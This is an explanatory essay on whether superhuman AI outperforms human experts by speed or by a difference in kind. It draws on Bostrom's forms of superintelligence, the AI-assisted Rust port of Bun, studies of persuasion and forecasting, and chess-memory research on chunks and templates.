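# Is superhuman AI likely to differ from human experts in kind or in speed?

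## What is the difference between being faster and being better in kind?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best human experts. Chess and Go programs became superhuman years ago, and AI is now superhuman in parts of mathematics too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI, many of them written so that a computer can check every step.

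A superhuman AI may do what a good mathematician or chess master does, only faster, or it may do something that no expert could do in any realistic amount of time. The two look much alike from outside, because either way the answer arrives before a person could have produced it. The difference matters most to whoever has to check the work. With enough time, a person can follow familiar reasoning that was produced quickly, but extra time may not help them follow reasoning of an unfamiliar kind.

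### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general kinds of thinking, and distinguishes three forms of it in chapter 3.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, the copy would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

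A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinker across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. AI makes this scenario more plausible, because anyone with the hardware can copy a program. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. There could then be ten billion copies of an AI for every one that runs today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth.

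Making one worker faster has a different effect from adding more workers. The reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, use the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time would find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra workers help most when a job splits into parts that they can do at the same time and check separately.

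A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom admits that this idea is murky, because nobody has experience of minds smarter than the smartest humans. He explains it through two comparisons.

One way to understand a difference in kind is to compare people with other animals. Elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees have no complex structured language, plan poorly over long periods and reason very little in the abstract. Neither slow thinking nor small numbers explains this. Some large animals' brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and human trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees, yet neither comes close to human thought. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, by contrast, have many of the distinctly human abilities in full. Bostrom attributes the gap to particular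 features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above those animals.

The other comparison is between people. Someone born with amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but otherwise thinks normally. Bostrom infers that such talents need specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. If one person can lack a talent that nearly everyone else has, the whole species may lack talents that some other mind could have.

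Both comparisons make it credible that minds can differ in kind. They are weaker evidence of how far a mind could surpass human ones, because every example lies at or below the human level. The amusia case is also less clear-cut, because a person who lacks an ability can sometimes get the same result another way. Someone who cannot hear a melody could still identify one, slowly, with an electronic tuner and a book of scores.

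Bostrom's definitions describe whole minds with general abilities, so no chess program is a superintelligence in his sense. We can still ask whether a machine is faster than people at a single task or better in kind, and the answer may vary by task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect that it will: human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities shaped by particular constraints and selection pressures, and the most capable machines need not have the same mix.

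### What "in kind" can mean

The phrase "better in kind" can stand for three different claims about an AI:

- experts could not have reached its results in any realistic amount of time;
- it works by methods or representations that experts do not use (a representation is the form in which a mind or a program holds what it knows);
- experts cannot understand its results even afterwards.

Bostrom's account of quality does not separate these three. The problems that only a quality superintelligence could solve would be beyond everyone else's practical reach, and they might require new ways of representing the world that are "too deep or too complicated" for people to find or to use. Perhaps the three do occur together in such a mind, but in simpler cases one can easily occur without the others.

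A pocket calculator multiplies in binary, with circuits unlike anything in the human brain. But anyone can work out the same product with a pencil, and nobody finds the answer mysterious.

The fast copy of a human brain is the reverse case. It uses human methods because it is a copy, and a patient reader could follow its notes, but its results could still be far beyond what any living expert could achieve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about AI researchers, which could spend the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes on one problem, or of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is five years old.

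People can easily check some results that they could not have found themselves. No one could split a hard 100-digit number into its two prime factors by hand in a lifetime, but once a computer has found the factors, a schoolchild can multiply them and see that they are right.

Finally, experts may be unable to understand a result even when the task was well within human ability. An AI could write an accounting program that does exactly what a human team's program does, but in code so tangled that no engineer can follow it.

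### The extra-time test

In many cases, we can distinguish a difference in speed from a difference in kind by asking whether a human expert with much more time and ordinary tools would match the AI's result. If so, the AI's advantage on that task is speed.

"Much more time" can mean months or years, but no more than a working life. Without a limit, the test would be meaningless, because a person with endless time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. "Ordinary tools" means books, paper and standard software, but not another AI of the same strength. For a job normally given to a team, a team of normal size can replace the single expert.

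*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes a similar test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. An AI counts as a *t*-AGI if it does better than most experts at most thinking tasks when each expert is allowed time *t*. A one-second task might be recognising an object in a picture, a one-hour task a set of exam problems, and a one-month task a new scientific discovery. Ngo also extends the test to groups, describing superintelligence as a system that could beat eight billion people working together for a year. Ngo's test fixes the experts' time and checks whether the AI wins, while the extra-time test gives the experts more time to see whether they catch up.

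A commenter on Ngo's post raised a difficulty that affects both. The physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because of many years of earlier thought. The commenter had once spent a month or two puzzling over a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had developed their own concepts for it, after which the consequences of fitting a weaker laser were immediately obvious. So the extra time has to include time to learn and build new ideas, as well as time to work through more cases. This makes the test harder to apply, because nobody can estimate with any confidence how long it would take to have an idea that no one has had, the way an experienced engineer can estimate how long a big translation job would take.

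### A clear case of speed: the port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its developers wrote most of it in the programming language Zig and were tired of fixing memory errors that caused leaks and crashes. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's AI, Claude, translate the Zig code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines. One engineer supervised the translation, and the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform 11 days after work began.

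A human team would recognise the procedure. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn each common Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Claude translated three files as a trial before starting on the other 1,445. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two more looked for faults, and another corrected them. The first complete draft did not work at all. Copies of Claude then worked through roughly 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

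Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and so has some interest in a striking comparison. But the verdict would be the same if the true figure were three years, because people could still do the job. Sumner had already done something similar without AI, starting Bun by porting part of another program by hand, line by line, from the language Go into Zig.

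Neither of the other meanings of "in kind" applies here. Sumner planned the work by asking how a person would do it. Sumner also reports that anyone who understands the old code can understand the new, because the aim was a version that the existing team could keep maintaining. The mistakes are familiar too. Most of the 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working) came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a Zig check that always runs became a Rust check that the compiler leaves out of finished releases. The developers have fixed all 19, and the port is in use. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

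The port took 11 days rather than a year, a factor of about 33 in calendar time, but much of that gain probably came from running many copies of Claude without stopping. Each copy was perhaps not much quicker than an engineer. At the peak, some 64 copies were working at once, day and night. Sixty-four copies working for all 11 days would total nearly 17,000 hours, though the true figure is lower because 64 was the peak. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in an ordinary year. In Bostrom's terms, the port owes as much to the collective form as to the speed form. The extra-time test does not separate the two, but it does not need to for the question of speed or kind, because in both cases the AI does work that people could do and does it sooner.

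That matters in practice because a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features, which Sumner says the team would never have accepted. People could have done the work in principle, but it stayed undone until it became cheap, in this case about $165,000 at list prices.

### Why doubtful cases need evidence about method

With Bun, all the evidence points the same way. Cases are harder to judge when experts with extra time would probably still fall short of the AI, or when no one can run the comparison. If the experts fall short, they may lack some ability that the AI has, or the AI may have done thousands of lifetimes of ordinary thinking. Even if the experts match the AI, the calculator shows that a machine may reach the same answer by an unfamiliar method and may fail where no person would. In both situations, we have to look at how the system works as well as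 what it achieves.

Chess is a good example of what that involves, and psychologists have studied it for decades. A player's working memory holds whatever the player is thinking about at the moment. Bostrom uses an estimate that it has room for four or five items, though one item may be a chunk, a familiar pattern that the player recognises as a unit. Look-ahead search means working through possible moves and the replies to them before choosing. For example, a player might see that if the bishop takes, the queen takes back, and then the rook is undefended. Pattern recognition means quickly recalling a judgement or a candidate move when the situation is familiar, as when a master glances at a board and sees at once that the king is in danger.

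Extra speed directly allows more look-ahead search, because a player who thinks twice as fast can examine twice as many lines of play in the same time. It does not enlarge working memory. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work out by slow calculation, and that would be a difference of method. Speed alone also does not give a player better patterns to recognize, unless the player has used it to gain more experience.

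The standard measure of playing strength registers none of this. An Elo rating is a number, which the player's results push up or down, and only the gap between two players' ratings has any meaning. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, which over a hundred games could mean 98 wins and two draws. The curve flattens towards the top without ever reaching 1. Even a player who is 500 or 600 points ahead should expect to give up a draw now and then, as ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* explains. (The official table of FIDE, the international chess federation, is rounded, and in ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* a lead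 of 750 points already counts as a certain win.)

Two chess programs could each be rated 800 points above the human champion for different reasons. One might judge positions no better than a club player but examine a hundred million of them before every move. The other might examine a few dozen and judge each of them better than any grandmaster. Both would have an expected score of 0.99 against the champion, so their results would not distinguish them. But if they had to move without looking ahead, the first would play like a club player and the second would still be very strong.

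## Could enough speed make up for any difference in kind?

The first of those two imaginary programs has only a club player's judgement, but makes up for it by examining positions at enormous speed. If speed can always make up for weaker judgement, quality superintelligence is not really a separate form. A smarter mind would just be a faster one with more memory, and an expert with enough time would match any AI.

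### The argument from universality

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and proved that one such machine, given the right instructions, can do the work of any other. It can run any ordinary computer program. A person with enough time and paper can also carry out the steps of any program, as Bostrom grants in an endnote to *Superintelligence*. So if there are problems that only a quality superintelligence can solve, they are beyond people only in practice, because people lack the time and paper.

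The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks that claiming people lack something no amount of automation could supply amounts to claiming that the world cannot be explained, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

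On this view, chimpanzees lack the ability entirely, and there is no higher ability that people lack. Deutsch compares this to numeral systems. Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, while the ten digits we use today can express any whole number. Another system might be quicker to write, but it could not express a whole number that ours cannot. Deutsch can also point out that people worked out quantum theory with the same kind of brain their hunter-gatherer ancestors had.

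One weakness is that a person can carry out steps without understanding them. Suppose that someone ran a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word that it writes. At one operation per second without stopping, the first word would take about 6,300 years, and the person would still have no idea why the calculation produced that word.

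The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, well enough to pass for a native speaker, without understanding any of them. Searle was arguing against the idea that running a program could give a machine understanding. Many philosophers reply that the person, the rulebook and the notes together might understand Chinese. That may be a good defense of machine understanding, but the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Similarly, a roomful of clerks could beat the world chess champion by running a chess engine on paper, even if none of them knew how a knight moves.

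Deutsch's claim is about understanding, so the clerks do not refute it. But the dilemma leaves out time. An explanation could be natural and still rest on more unfamiliar ideas than anyone could learn in one life. More paper would not help much, because the reader would still have to learn the ideas. People may well be universal in Deutsch's sense and still fail the extra-time test on many tasks.

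### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished speed from kind in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), two decades before Bostrom's book. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely thinks faster. A strongly superhuman mind would have to differ from ours in some way besides speed, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say how. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

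At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but it would presumably just have more of the thoughts dogs already have, such as those about food and smells. Dogs have together lived many billions of years without working out arithmetic, though this is weaker evidence than it may seem, since each dog starts again from almost nothing. Vinge thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

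If that is right, speed cannot make up for every difference in kind. But Deutsch could accept the dog example and deny that it shows anything about people, because he thinks dogs are below the threshold of universality and people are above it. The disagreement is therefore about whether there can be a further step beyond people, like the one from animals to people. The dog example cannot settle that, and neither can Turing's proof, which covers what a person can carry out but not what ideas a person will have.

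*Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's distinction between a system's direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is what the system can do itself, and here the three forms of superintelligence differ, because each is best at different kinds of task. Indirect reach also includes whatever the system could do by first building something else. A fast copy of a human brain could spend ten thousand years of its own time on AI research and build a quality superintelligence, which would then solve the original problem. In that sense, all three forms can do the same things.

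A mind has this indirect reach only if it can already do the necessary research. Speeding up a mind that can't, such as a dog's, doesn't help. Bostrom also notes that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that people eventually manage to build some form of superintelligence. Supervision depends on direct reach, because a measure that puts people level with superintelligence is a very poor guide to who could solve a given problem this year or check the answer.

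### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

The practical question is how much speed it takes to replace a given amount of quality. *Superintelligence 5* suggests imagining, for each task, a curve of how performance rises as a mind improves in a given respect. Nobody can draw this curve for most tasks, but a short calculation gives a good idea of it for look-ahead search in a game.

Suppose that a player considers *b* options at every turn. Looking one move ahead means examining *b* positions, two moves ahead *b* × *b*, and *d* moves ahead *b*^*d*. (A move here is a move by one side.) If the player has time for *N* positions, then *b*^*d* = *N*, and the depth is

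d = log N / log b.

Making the player 1,000 times faster multiplies *N* by 1,000 and so adds log 1,000 / log *b* to the depth, however fast the player was before.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and the simplest program looks at all of them. A better method, called alpha-beta pruning, skips lines that cannot affect the choice. If a program already has a safer move and finds one reply to a bishop move that wins its queen, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to the bishop move. At best, this cuts the effective number of options per position to the square root of 35, or about 5.9. Modern engines discard far more by judging which moves look promising, and their effective number can be roughly approximated as 2.

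| Options considered per move | Depth with 100 million positions | Depth with 100 billion positions | Gain from 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| 5.9 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 26.6 | 36.5 | 10.0 |

A thousandfold speed-up lets a player who considers 35 options at each turn look ahead almost one extra move for each side, while a player who considers only 2 can look ahead five. Speed therefore helps the more selective player about five times as much. Because better selection makes speed more useful, an AI that improves in both ways gains more than the two improvements would bring separately.

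By the same formula, a player that considers *b*₁ options at each move instead of *b*₂ has to be (*b*₁/*b*₂)^*d* times as fast to search *d* moves deep. The program that looks at everything would need to run about 100 million times faster to reach the 10.4 moves that pruning gives on the same hardware. To reach 26.6 moves, it would need to run about 10³³ times faster, which no computer will ever do. So speed can replace good selection in principle, but the speed required grows exponentially with depth.

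The formula simplifies real games by assuming the same number of options everywhere and ignoring how well the player judges the positions at the end of each line. A selective player can also throw away the best move. Alpha-beta pruning always finds a move as good as the full search would, but it needs good judgement to save work. It saves the most when the program tries the strongest moves first, and none if it tries them in the worst order.

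Vinge describes a much larger trade of the same sort. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals. People can try things out in their heads, which Vinge thinks lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A new ability produced what looks from outside like a gain in speed.

### Tasks with little room above trained people

Both sides so far assume that a better mind would have a lot to gain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people to stay in control of even very advanced AI. They consider chess a misleading example because human limits matter unusually much there. In many other tasks, they argue, trained people already perform close to the best possible level,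 because the remaining error comes from chance, which neither a faster mind nor a different one could remove.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish a few kinds of limit. Chess is limited by computation, which machines have plenty of. Writing has its own ceiling. Medical research is limited by missing knowledge, which somebody has to get from the world. On a podcast from the EFF, the digital-rights group, Narayanan said it isn't even clear what being a better writer would mean, and that no magic piece of text will persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

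Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions to make the view testable. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

#### Persuasion

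*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of persuasion so far, with 18,978 conversations. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

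The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, did worse than the debaters and trailed the AI by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters made 54% more factual claims afterwards but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

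Holding the AI to human message length and pace reduced its lead over the coached debaters to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

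This looks like a difference in speed. Message for message, the AI's arguments persuaded people no better than a good debater's. But nobody has yet tested debaters with all the extra time they would need. At their pace, a 294-word message would take nearly nine minutes, and six would take most of an hour. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and the debaters could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater who could paste in prepared paragraphs might do much better.

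The result counts against the general claim that trained persuaders are near the ceiling, since there was room for an effect about half as large again as the debaters'. It is harder to apply to the prediction itself, which was about getting people to act against their own interests, because changing your mind about a policy is not an action and the new opinion may suit you. The nearest test is the last experiment, where volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. Giving away 21 pence costs the giver something, but it is very different from being talked out of your savings, because the sum is small and many people are glad to give to a children's charity.

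The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that success in studies has not carried over to the real world, because an AI that wins a debate still cannot make people listen. If so, the next limit on persuasion is attention, and faster writing will do little to overcome it.

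#### Forecasting

AI has also advanced quickly at forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. The best AI forecasters are specialised systems, about six months ahead of general models. Most of these systems are ordinary frontier models inside a program that leads them through a long research process (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). A team of human forecasters would do similar work, but hiring one costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Where the two are equally accurate, the AI's advantage is speed and price.

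To disprove the prediction, AI would also have to beat the best people, not just equal them. An earlier post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), rates forecasters on a rough scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI scored about 30, professional forecasters about 35, and the strongest human team somewhere between 40 and 50. Even if AI has since caught up with the professionals, it may not have passed the strongest team, and the prediction was partly about teams with tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) counts both predictions as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, "soon to be" seems about right given the trend, but the prediction has not yet been shown to be false.

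The same post also discusses how much forecasts could still improve. The argument that they can't improve much rests on a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which found that betting markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film takings. But sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their games hard to predict. A better measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over many questions. In the sports data, markets scored 0.04 better than a forecaster who always says 50%. On a set of mostly geopolitical questions, professionals scored 0.13 better than the baseline, so political events must be more predictable than football.

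*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* then estimates how good the best possible AI might be, by analogy with past advances. The most generous estimate assumes that forecasters are as far from perfect as chess masters, who now lose to engines that start more than two pawns down. If a good market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. These are rough guesses, but they put numbers on the ceiling argument. There is probably some room to improve on the best human forecasters, but even a perfect forecaster would often be unsure.

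#### What is left of the ceiling argument

The ceilings on these two tasks do not show that superintelligence is incoherent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists that idea among six theses to reject. The way search works gives a reason to agree, because in a task with a deep enough tree of possibilities, better selection can keep improving results almost without limit. Speed is also still valuable where the ceiling is low, since a forecast made in minutes is more useful than an equally good one that takes three weeks.

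In their 2026 restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise human and organisational change, which they argue will set the pace of AI's effects. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved fast. When they had frontier systems attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

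Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example of a bottleneck, since AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. A mind running a million times faster would spend nearly all of that time waiting for patients to get better or worse. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether reformed rules and computer simulation could shorten the trials. A mind that could learn more from each patient would also shorten them, because it would need fewer patients. No amount of extra speed would have the same effect once a mind had drawn every conclusion it could from the results so far.

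## What do chess masters see that beginners do not?

A chess player who examines only two moves at each turn has to know which two are worth examining. Psychologists have been trying since the 1940s to explain how masters do this so well. Much of their evidence comes from a memory test that doesn't involve choosing moves.

### De Groot's recall task

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how chess players think. He found that masters remembered positions much better than weaker players, but he found no large differences in how far they looked ahead or how many moves they considered. To test memory, he showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked the player to set it up again on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that de Groot's grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares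 after seeing the position for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, still good by club standards, placed barely half correctly.

In later experiments with even shorter viewing times, masters who saw a board of 26 pieces for one second still placed about 70% of them correctly. That is about 18 pieces, too many for anyone to think about consciously one by one in a second.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a class A player (a good club player, two grades below master in the American system) and a beginner. Some positions came from real games, about 20 moves in, with around 25 pieces left. Others had pieces on random squares. After seeing a real position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player 8 and the beginner 4.

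On the random boards, the master's advantage disappeared. The master placed about two pieces, the class A player two and a half, and the beginner three. Gobet and Simon (1996) later read these figures off the original graph for their paper *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. A master with a photographic memory would have done well on both kinds of board.

### How chunks stretch a small memory

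Chase and Simon concluded that a chess master has an ordinary working memory but fits more into each item. If working memory has room for four items, a beginner who uses one item per piece can remember four pieces. After White castles kingside, the king might be on g1, with a rook on f1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. To the beginner this is six pieces, which is too many to remember. A master has seen the arrangement many times and stores it as one chunk.

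If Black has castled in the same way, a second chunk covers six more pieces. The third chunk could be a chain of three pawns with a bishop behind it, and the fourth could be a queen and rook lined up on an open file. The master has remembered 18 pieces as four chunks. Readers do something similar with words, which is why the letters of "elephants" are easier to remember in order than the same nine letters shuffled.

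On this account, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the details stay in long-term memory. Chase and Simon estimated that it takes about two seconds to recognise a chunk and store its label. After that, the player can retrieve each piece in a few tenths of a second.

Chase and Simon used the pauses between pieces to find the chunks. They filmed players rebuilding a position from memory and copying one that stayed in view on a board to one side. The film of the copying task showed when a player looked back at the original. Pieces placed after the same look were seldom more than two seconds apart, but the gap averaged about three seconds when the player looked again. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than about two seconds in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

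A pause might also mean that the player was hesitating or reaching for a piece, so the researchers checked whether the groups separated by pauses made sense in chess terms. Two pieces placed in quick succession tended to be connected in several ways, for instance by standing side by side, defending each other and having the same colour. Pieces placed before and after a long pause were connected about as often as any two pieces on the board.

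| Player | Pieces right, real position | Pieces right, random position | Size of first chunk | Chunks per real position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Class A player | 8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one colour, such as two rooks defending each other. Some were more abstract. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the positions, and in 11 of them the master had grouped the attacking pieces together, even where the pieces stood far apart and had only their target in common.

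The last column of the table shows that the master also recalled more chunks than the weaker players. This was a surprise, because if everyone has the same working memory, the master's chunks should have been larger but no more numerous. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger groups, or fill gaps by working out where a piece probably stood. They could not tell which explanation was right because they had tested only one master, who was out of practice.

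### Fifty thousand patterns

In the same year, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that recalled chess positions by recognising patterns it had stored. It identified each pattern through a series of small tests, such as checking which piece stood on a certain square. The program did better than the class A player but worse than the master. Extrapolating from its results, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) notes that other writers usually give this range as 50,000. A well-educated person knows roughly that many words.

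The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that 2,500 patterns might be enough. A castled king looks much the same for White and Black, and on either side of the board, so a player who remembered only how the pieces relate to each other could use one pattern for all four cases.

Gobet and Simon tested this idea with mirror images in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996). Reflecting a position from left to right moves a king from g1 to b1 and the pawns in front of it from f2, g2 and h2 to c2, b2 and a2. Every piece still attacks and defends the same pieces, and the position is exactly as good for each side unless someone can still castle. If Holding was right, players should remember the reflection as well as the original.

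In one experiment, 25 chess players tried to recall positions they had seen. Some positions were unchanged, some had White's and Black's set-ups exchanged, some were reflected from left to right, and some had both changes. Exchanging the colours made little difference to recall. Left-right reflection, with or without the exchange, lowered masters' recall from 77.3% to 62.9%, and that of class A players from 34.5% to 27.5%. None of the players seemed to notice the changes.

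A program that stored every pattern with its exact squares behaved in much the same way. It learned up to 70,000 patterns from several thousand grandmaster positions. Left-right reflection lowered its recall by 11.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.3 for the people. Its recall also rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 helped about as much as going from 30,000 to 60,000.

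The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma had found more evidence that location matters. When he assembled boards from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its usual corner, players remembered them almost as well as real positions. When he moved all four quarters of a single position to new corners, recall fell nearly to the level of random boards. Recall therefore seems to depend less on an overall picture of the game than on familiar groups of pieces in familiar places.

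These experiments undermine Holding's reason for preferring the smaller number, but they did not measure how many patterns any player knows. The figure of 50,000 is still an extrapolation from computer models. Masters also remembered the mirrored boards far better than random ones, so a lot of what they know still applies when a position is mirrored.

### Where the first theory fell short

Chess masters remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do, although the textbook version of Chase and Simon's result is that they have no advantage. In 12 of the 13 experiments that Gobet and Simon collected, the strongest group remembered more than the weakest. If skill made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 600 times. Most of the experiments were too small to detect the effect on their own, because a player rated 400 Elo points higher remembers only about one more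 piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

Chunking can explain fairly easily why masters recall even random boards better than beginners do. Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will sometimes recognize one that has arisen by chance, and simulated players with more patterns also recall random boards better.

Other results were harder to explain if players keep the labels in working memory, where a distraction should wipe them out. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position did little harm. Masters could also look at up to four or five boards in a row and then rebuild them all with reasonable accuracy. One master, who practised linking each position to the name of a famous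 player, reached nine boards and put as many as 160 pieces on the right squares. At four or five pieces per chunk, that would take more than 30 chunks, far too many for working memory.

*Chunks in expert memory*, by Gobet and Clarkson, found that the original experiment had also underestimated the size of chunks. Chase and Simon's players often picked up several real pieces at once, and a hand can hold only four or five. Gobet and Clarkson tested the same twelve people on a real board and on a computer screen, where they placed one piece at a time with a mouse. The masters' largest chunk was typically 7.5 pieces on the board and 14.8 on the screen, although they remembered no more of the position overall on the screen.

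Players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position on the screen, but the masters appeared to recall 4.5 with real pieces and real positions. Chase and Simon's master may have seemed to have more chunks than the other players because the master was putting large chunks down a handful at a time. However, Gobet and Clarkson tested only four masters, and several small chunks recalled in quick succession would look like a single large one.

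### Templates

Gobet and Simon revised the theory to account for these findings. In their version, a pattern that a player meets very often can develop into a template, with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for whatever varies from game to game.

For example, a master who often plays a particular opening might have a template for the position it usually leads to. Its core would include the central pawns and the castled kings. One slot might record which of two squares a bishop is on, and another whether the rooks have moved to the centre yet. Some slots would already contain the usual value, so the master would only need to correct the exceptions. The template also brings to mind typical plans and good moves for that kind of position.

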